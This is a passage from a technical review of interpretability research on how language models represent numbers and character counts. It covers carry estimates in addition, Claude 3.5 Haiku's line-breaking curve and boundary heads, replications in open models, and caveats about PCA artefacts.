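Each digit's cluster split further according to the carry from the right. The hidden states also varied smoothly with what Wen and colleagues call the carry potential, the carry before rounding down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the actual carry is 1. Most of the errors they analysed in detail were off by one, and errors were most common when the potential was close to a whole number.

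They modelled this as a noisy estimate of the potential, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 for three addends. You would expect the same error if the model added the next column exactly and assumed an average value for everything further right. With four and five addends, the fitted noise rises to 0.12 and 0.25, more than this explanation predicts. Either way, the models seem to combine a digit with a rough estimate of what lies to its right. This is a little like how a helix combines circles and a line, but it describes one column of the sum and not the whole number.

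### Patterns that survive a change of tokenizer

Some features of number representations are much the same however a model splits numbers. Cacioli's *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* compared two versions of Llama 3 8B with four models that read one digit at a time: Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Cacioli measured distances between the hidden states for numbers around 10 and 100, and tested whether logarithmic spacing fitted those distances better with an extra gap where numbers gain a digit.

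The extra gap improved the fit at every main layer tested in all six models. The step from 9 to 10 was between 1.4 and 2.3 times as long as an ordinary step, and there was no such jump at 15. The effect was much larger at 100 than at 10.

An extra token could explain the gap in the single-digit models, but Llama 3's tokenizer encodes 9, 10, 99 and 100 as one token each. Cacioli says at one point that the token count changes at 100 in every model, which is wrong for Llama 3. At 100, the extra gap raised the rank correlation with Llama's distances by 0.32, more than in Mistral, Gemma or Qwen, so the gap doesn't require a change in token count. Cacioli attributes it to the change in the number's written form, though how people use numbers of different lengths could also contribute.

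A helix has no such gap, because each step along its line and around its circles is the same size. Other results for models with whole-number tokens also show a break at 100. GPT-J's main direction breaks off there, and in Levy and Geva's PCA plot of Llama 3 8B, the numbers from 0 to 99 form a separate arc. A helix fitted only to two-digit numbers may therefore not extend to three-digit ones, whatever the tokenizer. The study doesn't show whether the single-digit models have circles. Cacioli could have used the numbers from 4 to 20 to test whether 4 lies unusually close to 14, but compared only models based on size and number of digits.

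*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in Qwen3, which mostly reads numbers digit by digit, and Olmo 3, which mainly uses groups of three digits. The models were asked questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Both families made more mistakes when the quantities were nearly equal. The models' preferences depended largely on which number was larger and which unit was larger, rather than on an exact conversion to one unit.

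For Qwen3-4B and metric lengths, these two comparisons alone explained 76% of the variation in the model's preference when the quantities were nearly equal, while the true difference between them explained only 2%. In both families, changing the parts of the hidden state that carried the two comparisons also changed the answers. Qwen3 and Olmo 3 therefore seem to use numerical size in similar ways despite their different tokenizers. But comparing sizes doesn't require remainders, so the experiment provides no evidence about circles.

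### The missing test

No study seems to have fitted the full helix to a model that reads numbers one digit at a time and patched it in, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with GPT-J, Pythia and Llama. The closest experiment is the intervention on Fourier directions in Gemma 4 12B. Feucht and colleagues caution that the addition mechanism they found in Llama 3.1 8B may not exist in other models.

The test would need care, because a model that reads one digit at a time can read the 4 in 47 directly from the 4's position, even if the hidden state at the 7 also represents the whole number. Mistral 7B seemed to read digits this way when Zhu, Dai and Sui replaced the hidden state at one digit of 5678.

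Suppose a researcher fits a helix to the hidden states at the last digit of two-digit numbers, then replaces the state at the 7 in the prompt "47 + 25 =" with the fitted vector for 12. The model should answer 37 if it adds using the helix, but 67 if it reads each digit from its own position, because it would then treat the first number as 42.

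## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in a line

The numbers discussed so far all appear in the text, as digits or as words. A language model may also have to track quantities that the text never states, such as the number of characters since the last line break. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's production models, tracks this count. As the count grows, the model's hidden states move along a curve that looks like a helix when plotted in three dimensions but works quite differently from the number helix.

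### The task

Source code, emails and court rulings often have line breaks at a fixed width, and a model trained on such text has to predict the breaks along with the words. If you wrap the Gettysburg Address at 40 characters, the fourth line is "dedicated to the proposition that all", which has 37 characters. Adding a space and the next word, "men", would make 41, so the line ends after "all".

A language model receives text as a list of tokens, with nothing to indicate how many characters each one contains. To decide whether the next word fits on a line, it has to work out the length of the line so far, the length of that word, and the maximum line width, which it can only infer from earlier lines.

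Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line. Several of their experiments use a single passage wrapped at 50 characters. Its last line has reached 42 characters, the next word, "aluminum", would add ten with its space and full stop, and Haiku correctly predicts a line break.

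The researchers first tried probes and patching, but made little progress because they were probing for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They had more success after breaking the hidden states down into sparsely active features, the approach that had also revealed how Haiku adds.

### A curve in six dimensions

Ten features in the early layers respond to the character count. Each is active over one stretch of the line, for example from about 35 to 55 characters or from 45 to 65. For most character counts, two features are active at once. The stretches get wider further along the line.

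Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in a particular area. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that the combination of active cells encodes the animal's location. In Haiku, the combination of active features likewise encodes a position along the line.

Gurnee and colleagues found the curve by averaging the hidden states after layer 2 at each count from 1 to 150 and applying PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. The ten features alone reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature, so the features and the curve are two descriptions of the same structure.

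A linear probe alone would not have revealed the curve. It predicts the character count from the hidden states after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, but half a cycle of a wave, rising from its lowest point to its highest, fits a straight line about as well, with an R² of 0.986. More generally, Karkada and colleagues proved that when vectors consist of waves and the slow ones are strongest, a linear probe can recover position from the first few components, and each faster wave makes the estimate more precise.

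To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the curve's directions from one early layer. This had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" passage, they replaced the average state for a count of 42 with the average state for other counts, at the last two tokens and in three adjacent layers. This changed whether Haiku broke the line, even when they replaced only the part within the six dimensions. The replacement experiment covers only one passage, but together with the deletions it is good evidence that the curve contains the count Haiku uses.

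### How attention adds up token lengths

Haiku's embeddings encode each token's length. However, an attention head cannot easily add up these lengths, because its attention weights sum to 1 and it therefore computes an average rather than a total.

In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple way around this. Suppose a head gives a fixed share α of its attention to each token since the last line break and the rest to the line break itself, which contributes nothing. If each token contributes a vector proportional to its length, the output is α times the total number of characters. Take the opening line "Four score and seven years ago our", and assume that each word is one token together with the space before it. With α = 0.05, the output at "our" is

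0.05 × (4 + 6 + 4 + 6 + 6 + 4 + 4) = 0.05 × 34 = 1.7.

The method stops working after 1/α = 20 tokens, when no attention remains for the line break.

Haiku's attention heads use the line break in a similar way, but several heads compute the character count together, mainly five in layer 0, the model's first layer. Each of these five attends only to the line break for the first few tokens and then to the most recent tokens. They switch at different points in the line.

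One attention head shifts its attention away from the line break after about four tokens. Before that, it supports counts of 5 to 20 characters and suppresses counts of 30 to 80, since the line has only just begun. Once it no longer attends to the line break, its default estimate is about 40 characters, or roughly eight tokens of five characters each. It lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long.

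Each layer 0 head's output lies almost along a straight ray, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. Predictions from the five heads match the true count with an R² of 0.93. Eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97, because the layer 1 heads refine the first estimate. Gurnee and colleagues left out the MLPs, which affect the count about a quarter as much as attention does, so their account of this step is incomplete.

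### Detecting the edge of the line

Line-break tokens have their own curve, which represents the width of the line that just ended. Haiku seems to compute it in much the same way, using partly different heads. Line widths vary because words rarely fill a line exactly, and Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

Haiku then compares the two curves using attention. An attention head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each earlier token. The larger the dot product of the two, the more attention the head gives to that earlier token. For a simplified version of the comparison, put a count i at the angle 2πi/200 on a circle and a line width k at 2πk/200. If the head's weights rotate one circle against the other by ε characters, the dot product is

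cos(2π(k − i − ε)/200).

The dot product is largest when ε characters remain, whatever the line width. The period of 200 is arbitrary, but it has to be longer than the longest line. A straight number line would not work, because the dot product would then be proportional to i × k. That product is 1,480 for the 37th character of a 40-character line and 6,000 for the 60th character of a 100-character line, although the second line has much more room left.

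Gurnee and colleagues found this rotation in the weights of what they call boundary heads. Before the rotation, the directions for counts and widths are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.25. After it, the direction for each count aligns almost perfectly with the direction for a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

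Haiku uses sets of about three boundary heads, each with a different offset. One head is not enough, because its output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The first head in a set responds most to changes between 0 and 10 characters left and between 15 and 20, the second between 10 and 20, and the third between 5 and 15. Together they produce an evenly spaced curve for the number of characters left, with 92% of its variance in two dimensions. Replacing the value on this curve in the "aluminum" passage also changed whether Haiku predicted a line break.

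### Whether the next word fits

About 90% of the way through its layers, the model represents the space left in the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. Each combination is therefore like a point on a grid, and one flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. After "all" in the Gettysburg Address, 3 characters remain and "men" needs 4, so the point falls just on the line-break side of the boundary.

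Gurnee and colleagues tested this boundary on real text. Given a random place where the line should break and a random place where it shouldn't, the boundary ranked the two correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's predictions of the next word, and this simple account also leaves out words made of several tokens.

Some features activate only when the likely next word is too long for the remaining space, and they make a line break more probable. Others activate when the word just fits, and they make a break less probable.

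Haiku doesn't seem to give the line break the probability of every word that is too long to fit, though in principle it could. Gurnee and colleagues compared its predictions at the ends of lines with its predictions for the same text without line breaks, and the two were quite different.

### Inputs that disrupt the count

The heads that measure line length normally attend from one line break to the previous one. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of them also attend to the characters @@, which mark the start of a section in a git diff (a list of the changes made to a file). In a diff, it can make sense to start counting from that marker. When the researchers inserted @@ in the "aluminum" passage without changing the line's length, the heads divided their attention between the marker and the previous line break, and Haiku no longer predicted the break correctly.

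They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same two positions. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely next token. The few that were very disruptive mostly resembled code or delimiters, such as >> and }}. The probability of a break started at 0.79, and strings that drew more attention away from the line breaks tended to reduce it more.

This fits the proposed mechanism, but it is only a correlation. Strings that look like code could also make Haiku less confident that it is reading wrapped prose. A related experiment weakens this objection. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Haiku directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, inserting @@ also changed its answer.

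### Why the curve ripples

Haiku represents the character counts in six dimensions, which is a compromise. If it had 150 dimensions to spare, it could give each count nearly its own direction and let only neighbouring counts overlap. In a single dimension, it would have to represent the counts by vectors of very different lengths, and a transformer's normalization steps remove most differences in length. The curve has to bend back and forth to keep 150 positions distinguishable in six dimensions, and Gurnee and colleagues call these bends ripples.

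A physical simulation illustrates the argument. It places 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and numbers them in a ring. Each point attracts the six nearest points on either side of it in the ring and repels all the others. The points settle into a rippled curve like Haiku's. In three dimensions, they form a curve like the seam of a baseball. The ripples get stronger if each point attracts fewer neighbours or there are more dimensions.

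The ripples can also be explained as the result of dropping Fourier components. Suppose the ideal similarity between two counts depends only on the gap between them, and is high for small gaps and zero for larger ones. The natural coordinates are then waves, with a circle for each frequency, as with the months in Karkada and colleagues' theory. Reproducing the ideal pattern exactly requires all the waves, but the best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the strongest, which here are the slowest.

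The table shows the effect by comparing one circle of period 200 with a combination of three equally large circles of periods 200, 100 and 67. It gives the cosine similarity of two counts in each case.

| Gap between the counts | One circle | Three circles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 0.31 | −0.44 |
| 70 | −0.59 | 0.02 |
| 100 | −1.00 | −0.33 |

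One slow circle hardly distinguishes counts that are 10 apart. Adding faster circles makes the similarity between counts drop more sharply as they get further apart, but it then falls below zero, rises, and falls again. Gurnee and colleagues found the same "ringing" in the similarities between Haiku's count vectors. From layer 0 to layer 3, the central peak gets narrower and the ringing gets stronger, as you would expect if the model were adding faster circles to represent counts more precisely.

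Fourier waves describe the real curve well, explaining at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components. They don't account for the loss of precision at higher counts, because they treat all positions alike.

With the waves, rotating each circle by the right angle moves every count along the curve by the same number of characters. A boundary head needs this operation to compare counts with line widths. The physical simulation lacks this property, as do most tightly packed curves. Packing alone therefore doesn't explain Haiku's curve, and the need to make this comparison may have helped to shape it.

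A helix-like plot of the first three principal components is weak evidence for the packing argument by itself. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Maxwell Shinn's finding that PCA produces wave-like components from smooth data even when nothing in the data oscillates. The ringing is better evidence because it also appears in similarities between the vectors, which don't depend on PCA.

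Waves can also arise for other reasons, since Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts the ripples in the vectors for years without assuming limited space. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends that theory to other symmetries, including the spherical arrangement of stars and planets in language models. These theories don't apply directly to character counts, because a count of 42 is not a word and has no co-occurrence statistics. But they show that waves arise whenever similarity depends only on distance, so we can't infer from the ripples why a model has that pattern of similarity.

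A small experiment does support a role for limited space. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress twelve features whose correlations followed a cycle, like those of the months. The features formed a circle when the networks had fewer than six dimensions, and each feature had its own direction when they had twelve. But between six and ten dimensions, networks with a nonlinear output arranged the features in opposite pairs. A shortage of dimensions can therefore lead to a circle, but doesn't always, even when the data are cyclic.

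### How the count curve differs from the number helix

Gurnee and colleagues liken their character-count curve to the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers. Both combine waves of several periods. The number helix's T = 10 circle groups numbers by last digit, so 42 and 52 share a point on it. The ripples in the count curve instead separate nearby counts. The representation of 42 is more like that of 43 than that of 47, and more like that of 47 than that of 52.

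The periods also have different origins. The helix's periods divide 100 and reflect how people write numbers. The periods of the waves in the count curve seem to depend on the range of counts the model has to represent, and they have no special relation to multiples of 10. The count curve most closely matches the parts of the helix that track size, which are its line and its T = 100 circle.

This difference fits the tasks. Addition requires an exact last digit, while line breaking requires a rough position that becomes precise near the edge, and the last digit of the count is irrelevant. Classifiers trained to predict the count from Haiku's hidden states after layer 1 have a typical error of 5 characters. That is half a turn of a T = 10 circle, so they could hardly recover the last digit. Haiku does have features for last digits when it adds, which suggests that the task rather than the model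 determines which kind of representation appears.

The two mechanisms rely on related trigonometry. The Clock algorithm adds angles, while a boundary head subtracts one angle from another, and the dot product of a query and a key does the necessary multiplication automatically:

cos x · cos y + sin x · sin y = cos(x − y).

The evidence for how Haiku compares two counts is more complete than the evidence for how GPT-J adds two numbers, because no one has isolated the corresponding step in GPT-J.

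### A countdown shared across tasks

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, later found a similar arrangement in an open model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They asked it to write sentences of a given length that end in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For lengths up to 10 words, the model almost always wrote the correct number of words. At 24 words, its median error was still less than four words.

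Researchers used activation patching to trace where the model stores and uses the target length. In "10-word", the token after the number stores the length from about layer 4, and later tokens read it at layer 18. When the stored state was replaced with one from a prompt for a shorter sentence, the model was ready sooner to write the final word. Replacing it after layer 18 had almost no effect.

Three attention heads in layer 18 read the stored length. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, another starts to respond around the middle, and the third is strongest just before the end. Haiku's boundary heads similarly respond to different ranges of the remaining distance.

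Llama uses the same heads when it has to infer the target from context. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of letters and digits, of equal length, followed by a third. The model predicted that the third would be about as long as the first two, whose length it stores at their closing quotation marks. The strings in these prompts had 30, 40 or 50 characters. When the researchers replaced the states at those marks with states from prompts with strings of 10 to 24 characters, the model usually predicted that the third string would end near the new length.

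The model also stores lengths in a common format across tasks. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the keys for sentence lengths, random strings and DNA sequences. For each length in one task, they found the length in another task with the most similar key. The matched lengths lay close to a straight line (r² between 0.93 and 0.97), as if the model converted between units at a fixed rate.

The keys for target lengths and the queries for current positions form two similar curves. In two of the three heads, the query for each position is most similar to the key for the equal target length, so the match is strongest near the end of the string. The third head matches early positions with longer targets. The similarities also show ringing, as in Haiku. The two models therefore appear to share the same geometric arrangement, although they come from different companies.

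The evidence for the curve itself is weaker in Llama than in Haiku. The patching experiments show that Llama uses the stored lengths, but Dunefsky and colleagues did not test whether moving a state along the curve changes the count to match. It is also unclear whether Llama counts characters, as Haiku does, or tokens, because the longer random strings in the experiment have more of both.

The evidence that other tasks use the heads is even more tentative. Dunefsky and colleagues made probes from the heads' output on the sentence task and searched 10,000 text samples and 5,000 chat conversations for places where the probes gave high values. These included the ends of tweets in news articles, cryptographic hashes of fixed length, haikus, and cells in text tables. In all of them, information about how much is left to write would help the model. However, they picked the examples by hand from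 summaries written by another language model and did not test whether switching off the heads would change Llama's predictions in these cases.

Two of the three researchers had also led the Haiku study, so this is not an independent replication. Researchers outside Anthropic have since looked for the curve in other models, in papers such as *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*.

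## Searching for the character-count curve in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, published in February 2026, Sinii and Balagansky of T-Tech repeated the line-breaking experiments on open models. They took 1,000 web documents without line breaks, wrapped them at 150 characters, and checked whether each model's most likely next token at the end of a line contained a line break.

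| Models | Line breaks predicted |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, Small to XL | 12.3% to 19.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 39.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and larger | 60.7% to 67.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 63.9% to 75.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 71.1% to 78.1% |

GPT-2 XL has more than three times as many parameters as Pythia-410M but gets only 19.7% of the breaks. Sinii and Balagansky attribute this to training data, especially how much formatted text it contains. This is plausible because Pythia's training text includes source code, emails and court rulings, where fixed-width lines are common, while GPT-2's came from ordinary web pages. But the two families also represent token positions differently, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

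Size does matter among small models. All the Pythia models learned from the same text, yet accuracy jumps from 36.1% to 63.8% between 160 and 410 million parameters. A larger Pythia model reaches only 66.4%. (The score covers only the places where a line should end, so a model that predicted breaks everywhere would do very well.)

Sinii and Balagansky also trained linear probes on seven models to predict the number of characters since the last line break. At each model's best layer, they averaged the hidden states for each count and applied PCA to the averages.

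| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The character count becomes readable at a later layer than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a probe already worked very well after layer 1. How well a probe works is also a poor guide to how well the model breaks lines. The probe does slightly worse on Pythia-410M than on Pythia-160M, although the larger model predicts far more of the line breaks. The larger model may have gained the ability to use the count, or to infer the line width from earlier lines.

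Gemma 3 4B has the highest share of variance in three components but one of the weakest probes. The two figures can diverge because averaging removes the scatter among hidden states with the same count, so the averages can form a neat curve even when the individual states lie far from it.

The closest match to Haiku comes from individual features. Sinii and Balagansky used published sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2. These networks break hidden states down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features most sensitive to position are active over one stretch of the line, such as one in Llama that peaks near 62 characters and one in Gemma that peaks near 69. In all three models, the peaks of the top 20 features cover almost the whole line. The selected features also reproduce most of the curve in Llama and Gemma, but the match is looser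 in GPT-2.

All the lines had the same width, however, so a token 42 characters into a line was always about 108 characters from the line's end. A feature for the space remaining would look just like a feature for the number of characters so far. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem when studying Haiku by varying the line width.

### Does the curve really turn once per line?

On a plot of the first two principal components, the averages form a loop. Sinii and Balagansky measured the angle at each count and fitted a straight line to the angles to get a period. The total turn in the table is the average change in angle per step multiplied by the 149 steps in a line of text.

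| Model | Average step | Steps in the main direction | Total turn | Fitted period | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.94° | 99.2% | 289° | 154.7 | 0.983 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.90° | 97.7% | 283° | 154.2 | 0.977 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.76° | 80.0% | 262° | 155.1 | 0.930 |
| GPT-2 | 1.82° | 57.7% | 271° | 177.1 | 0.894 |

They point out that the period of about 155 in the three stronger models matches the line length. (They give the period in tokens, but the counts are in characters.) However, none of the curves completes a full turn. The fitted periods suggest that they do because the angle changes faster in the middle of the line than at the ends.

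They also report that the curve runs counterclockwise in Llama and Qwen and clockwise in Gemma and GPT-2. This difference is not meaningful, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and flipping one component's sign reverses the direction of the curve.

The loop could be an example of the artefact that Shinn found, in which PCA turns smooth data into waves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what happens with a random walk, in which every step goes in a random direction. For a long walk in very many dimensions, the position along the kth principal component after t of n steps is proportional to

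(1/k) · cos(πkt/n),

and that component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component falls steadily from one end of the walk to the other and accounts for 61%. The second falls and then rises again, and accounts for 15%. Plotted against each other, they make an open loop around the centre. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula very closely.

Much as in Karkada and colleagues' theory of months, the waves appear because the similarity between two points on the walk depends mainly on how many steps separate them. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also found waves when they gave the walk momentum or pulled it back towards a centre.

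The angle measurement would make a random walk look like a clean rotation. With 150 points, the walk's ideal curve turns through 233°, always in the same direction. A straight line fits the angles with an R² of about 0.98 and gives a period of about 184. The period depends only on the length of the walk, so with 300 points it would be about 368.

A row of overlapping features, each covering one stretch of a line, is an even closer parallel. *From Signals to Trajectories* (2026), a guide to analysing recordings of brain activity, warns that similar responses shifted in time can look like a rotation under PCA when nothing oscillates. The features are shifted responses of this kind. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) sensibly treats a bend in its PCA plot as meaningful only because a separate measure of the model's errors changed in the same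 way.

The artefact doesn't explain every detail. Two waves like those in the formula can produce a turn of at most 270° if the first is at least as strong as the second, but the curves in Llama and Qwen turn slightly further. Something seems to draw the two ends of these curves together, perhaps because tokens at both ends of a line are close to a line break.

The order and smoothness of the curve are real properties of these models, but PCA would give roughly one turn per line for any smooth path through 150 ordered points. As with Kantamneni and Tegmark's T = 100 circle, the data would have to cover more than one turn to show that the period is real.

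### Longer lines and deleted directions

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) extended the range of line widths to 300 characters. They measured how far Llama 3.1 8B's first predicted line break fell from the correct position in wrapped text. The average error was 13.5 characters, much of it from a minority of breaks that were 40 to 100 characters too early.

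For lines of up to 150 characters, their description of the curve agrees with Sinii and Balagansky's. A linear probe works best at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86, and three principal components account for 96.8% of the variance of the averages. Their fitted period is 154.77, but they used the same method, so this does not make the period more credible.

They then compared individual hidden states with an ideal helix, which places a count v at

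(cos(2πv/155), sin(2πv/155), v/155).

The helix accounted for 69% of the variance over counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% over counts from 20 to 300. Todd and colleagues explain that the fit drops because the curve does not turn a second time in these three dimensions. Llama's curve therefore isn't periodic like the number helix. On a true circle of period 155, counts of 10 and 165 would share a point, as 7 and 17 do on the T = 10 circle. That overlap would not help in a task that depends on telling short lines from long ones.

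However, the three directions were fitted to lines of 150 characters. Llama also makes larger errors on wide lines, so it may represent high counts poorly in any form.

Deletion experiments show that Llama uses the count. When Todd and colleagues removed the top three principal components from layer 5, the error at a width of 150 characters rose from 7.6 to 22.5. Removing three random directions had no effect, but this is a weak control because random directions contain very little of the variation in the hidden states.

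Removing the three directions of the fitted helix hardly changed the error on lines of up to 150 characters, but increased it on wider lines. Those directions came from probes trained to read the helix's coordinates, and the model may read the count from other directions. The model evidently depends on the subspace that PCA found, but deleting a whole subspace removes the count whatever its shape, so this doesn't show that the count forms a helix.

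Neither study looked for boundary heads like the ones in Haiku that compare the count with the line width. The closest equivalent in an open model is the set of countdown heads that Dunefsky and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B.

### Training a model towards an ideal shape

Todd and colleagues also tried to improve Llama by tidying its representations. They used low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a model's otherwise fixed weights. They trained one adapter on the correct next tokens, as usual, and another only to bring the averaged hidden states closer to an ideal shape, without reference to the model's answers.

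They did this for line breaking and for questions such as "What month is four months after June?" For line breaking, the target was the helix of period 155 at layer 5. For months, it was a set of circles at layer 18 with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, which represent the starting month and the number of months to add. Feucht and colleagues had found that Llama uses base-10 circles of this kind to answer month questions. The training examples covered widths of up to 150 characters and month totals of up to 24, and the tests covered widths of up to 300 and totals of up to 96.

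| Change to Llama 3.1 8B | Line-breaking error, in characters | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 36.3% |
| Ordinary training | 4.6 | 71.9% |
| Training towards the ideal helix or circles | 7.3 | 73.3% |
| Training a linear probe to read the exact value | 7.9 | 45.9% |
| Training towards an evenly spaced line | 8.4 | 60.5% |
| Training towards its own averages, spread further apart | 9.0 | 61.9% |
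| Training towards the ideal shape in random directions | 10.6 | 28.4% |
| Patching in the improved helix or circles, without training | 12.9 | 37.3% |

In the fourth row, Todd and colleagues kept the probe fixed and trained the adapter to bring the probe's reading closer to the true number.

It is remarkable that training on shape alone works, and Todd and colleagues see it as support for the earlier accounts of both mechanisms. For line breaking, their other results seem to weaken that support. Training for a plain numerical reading of the count does nearly as well as training for a helix. Ordinary training reduces the error most but barely improves the helix's fit (from 69% to 73% of the variance), while training on the helix raises the fit to 93% but leaves a larger error. When Todd and colleagues imposed an ideal helix on the three main principal components, which the deletions had shown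 to matter, the error stayed at 13.2 characters. Llama benefits from a more precise count, but there is little evidence that the count has to lie on a helix.

The evidence for circles is stronger with months. Accuracy was almost 13 percentage points higher with the circles than with the evenly spaced line, and training with the numbers shuffled among the positions on the circles cut it to 10.2%. Ordinary training also improved the circular fit, although it made no explicit use of circles. At layer 18, R² for the total rose by an average of 0.23 for periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, compared with about 0.04 for other periods. Circular probes trained on plain addition problems transferred reasonably well to months, but linear probes trained on addition did not.

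The main accuracy figure for months is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of many settings. When Todd and colleagues chose the settings using only totals from 25 to 36, ordinary training and circle training both scored 62.8%.

The last row of the table is the most puzzling. Copying the tidier helix from the trained model into the original reduced the line-breaking error by only 0.6 characters, and copying the circles raised accuracy on months by one point. If the tidier helix had caused the improvement, copying it should have produced much of the same benefit.

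In the months task, the improvement was elsewhere in the same hidden state. Todd and colleagues found the 16 directions in which the original and trained models differed most, and copying those raised accuracy to 68.9%. These directions mainly encode the sum. Replacing each question's values along them with the average across questions with the same sum still gave 60.5% accuracy, while averaging across questions with the same number of months to add gave 22.2%. Training the model to represent the two addends more cleanly had evidently also improved its representation of their sum, in directions outside the circles being trained.

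For line breaking, the changes are more diffuse. Copying the 64 directions that differed most at layer 5 had no effect, but copying 1,024 of them reduced the error to 9.3 characters. To produce a cleaner helix, the adapter had to change the first six layers, which altered much else in the hidden states. The training result therefore doesn't show that later layers read the count from the helix. Unlike the month adapter, this one also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 65.4% to 62.5%.

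### Brackets, indentation and tables

A model that can count characters might represent other positions in a text in the same way. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. They tested for curves representing how deeply brackets were nested, how far Python code was indented, the row and column of a table cell, and the magnitude of a number (its power of ten). The ranges in this table cover all three models.

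| Quantity | Probe score on unseen tokens | Components needed for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Table column, 0 to 8 | 98% to 100% | 1 |
| Bracket depth, 0 to 10 | 53% to 57% | 1 |
| Indentation level, 0 to 5 | 94% to 95% | 2 to 3 |
| Table row, 0 to 14 | 75% to 82% | 1 to 4 |
| Power of ten, 0 to 8 | R² of 0.54 to 0.69 | 4 to 5 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that the curve from Haiku reappears for table columns and bracket depth. But averages with over 90% of their variance in one component lie close to a straight line, whereas Haiku's curve needed six components to reach 95%. In Gemma 2 2B, the averages for bracket depths from 2 to 10 are nearly identical, and only depth 0 stands apart. This looks more like a signal for whether the text is inside brackets than a count of depth. The probe for bracket depth was at least 99% accurate on its training data, so it had largely memorized its examples.

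They suggest that simple shapes appear when a token itself reveals the quantity, and more complicated ones when the model has to combine information from several positions. Bracket depth is an odd example of the first kind, since an opening bracket looks the same at every depth. Character count clearly belongs to the second kind, yet Haiku represents it as an orderly curve.

Bassi and Tomar's result for magnitude seems to conflict with the logarithmic number lines that AlQuabeh and colleagues and Cacioli found. Bassi and Tomar saw no clear order in the averages, and none of the top sparse features in the Gemma models rose or fell steadily with magnitude. Tokenization may partly explain the conflict. Gemma 2 and Qwen3 read numbers one digit at a time, so at the 4 in 4711 the model has not yet processed the digits that put the number in the thousands. If the labels covered every digit of a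 number, hidden states with the same label would contain very different information.

Bassi and Tomar also looked for attention heads that transform the curves, as Haiku's boundary heads do. Their twist score measures how much a head's query weights change the relative distances between the averages. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3 and 0.33 in the Gemma models, and Qwen3's high-scoring heads kept the levels roughly in order. However, Haiku's boundary heads rotate one curve relative to another, and a pure rotation would have a twist score of zero because it leaves all distances unchanged.

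Bassi and Tomar's patching experiment swapped the three main components between tokens with different values, which greatly reduced the accuracy of the probes. The workshop abstract calls this causal confirmation, but the full paper more cautiously describes it as evidence of where the information is, because they did not check whether the model's output changed. The drop was also almost guaranteed, since they chose the components that best separated the averages and then tested whether a probe could still separate the values after the swap.

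### A helix for progress through an answer

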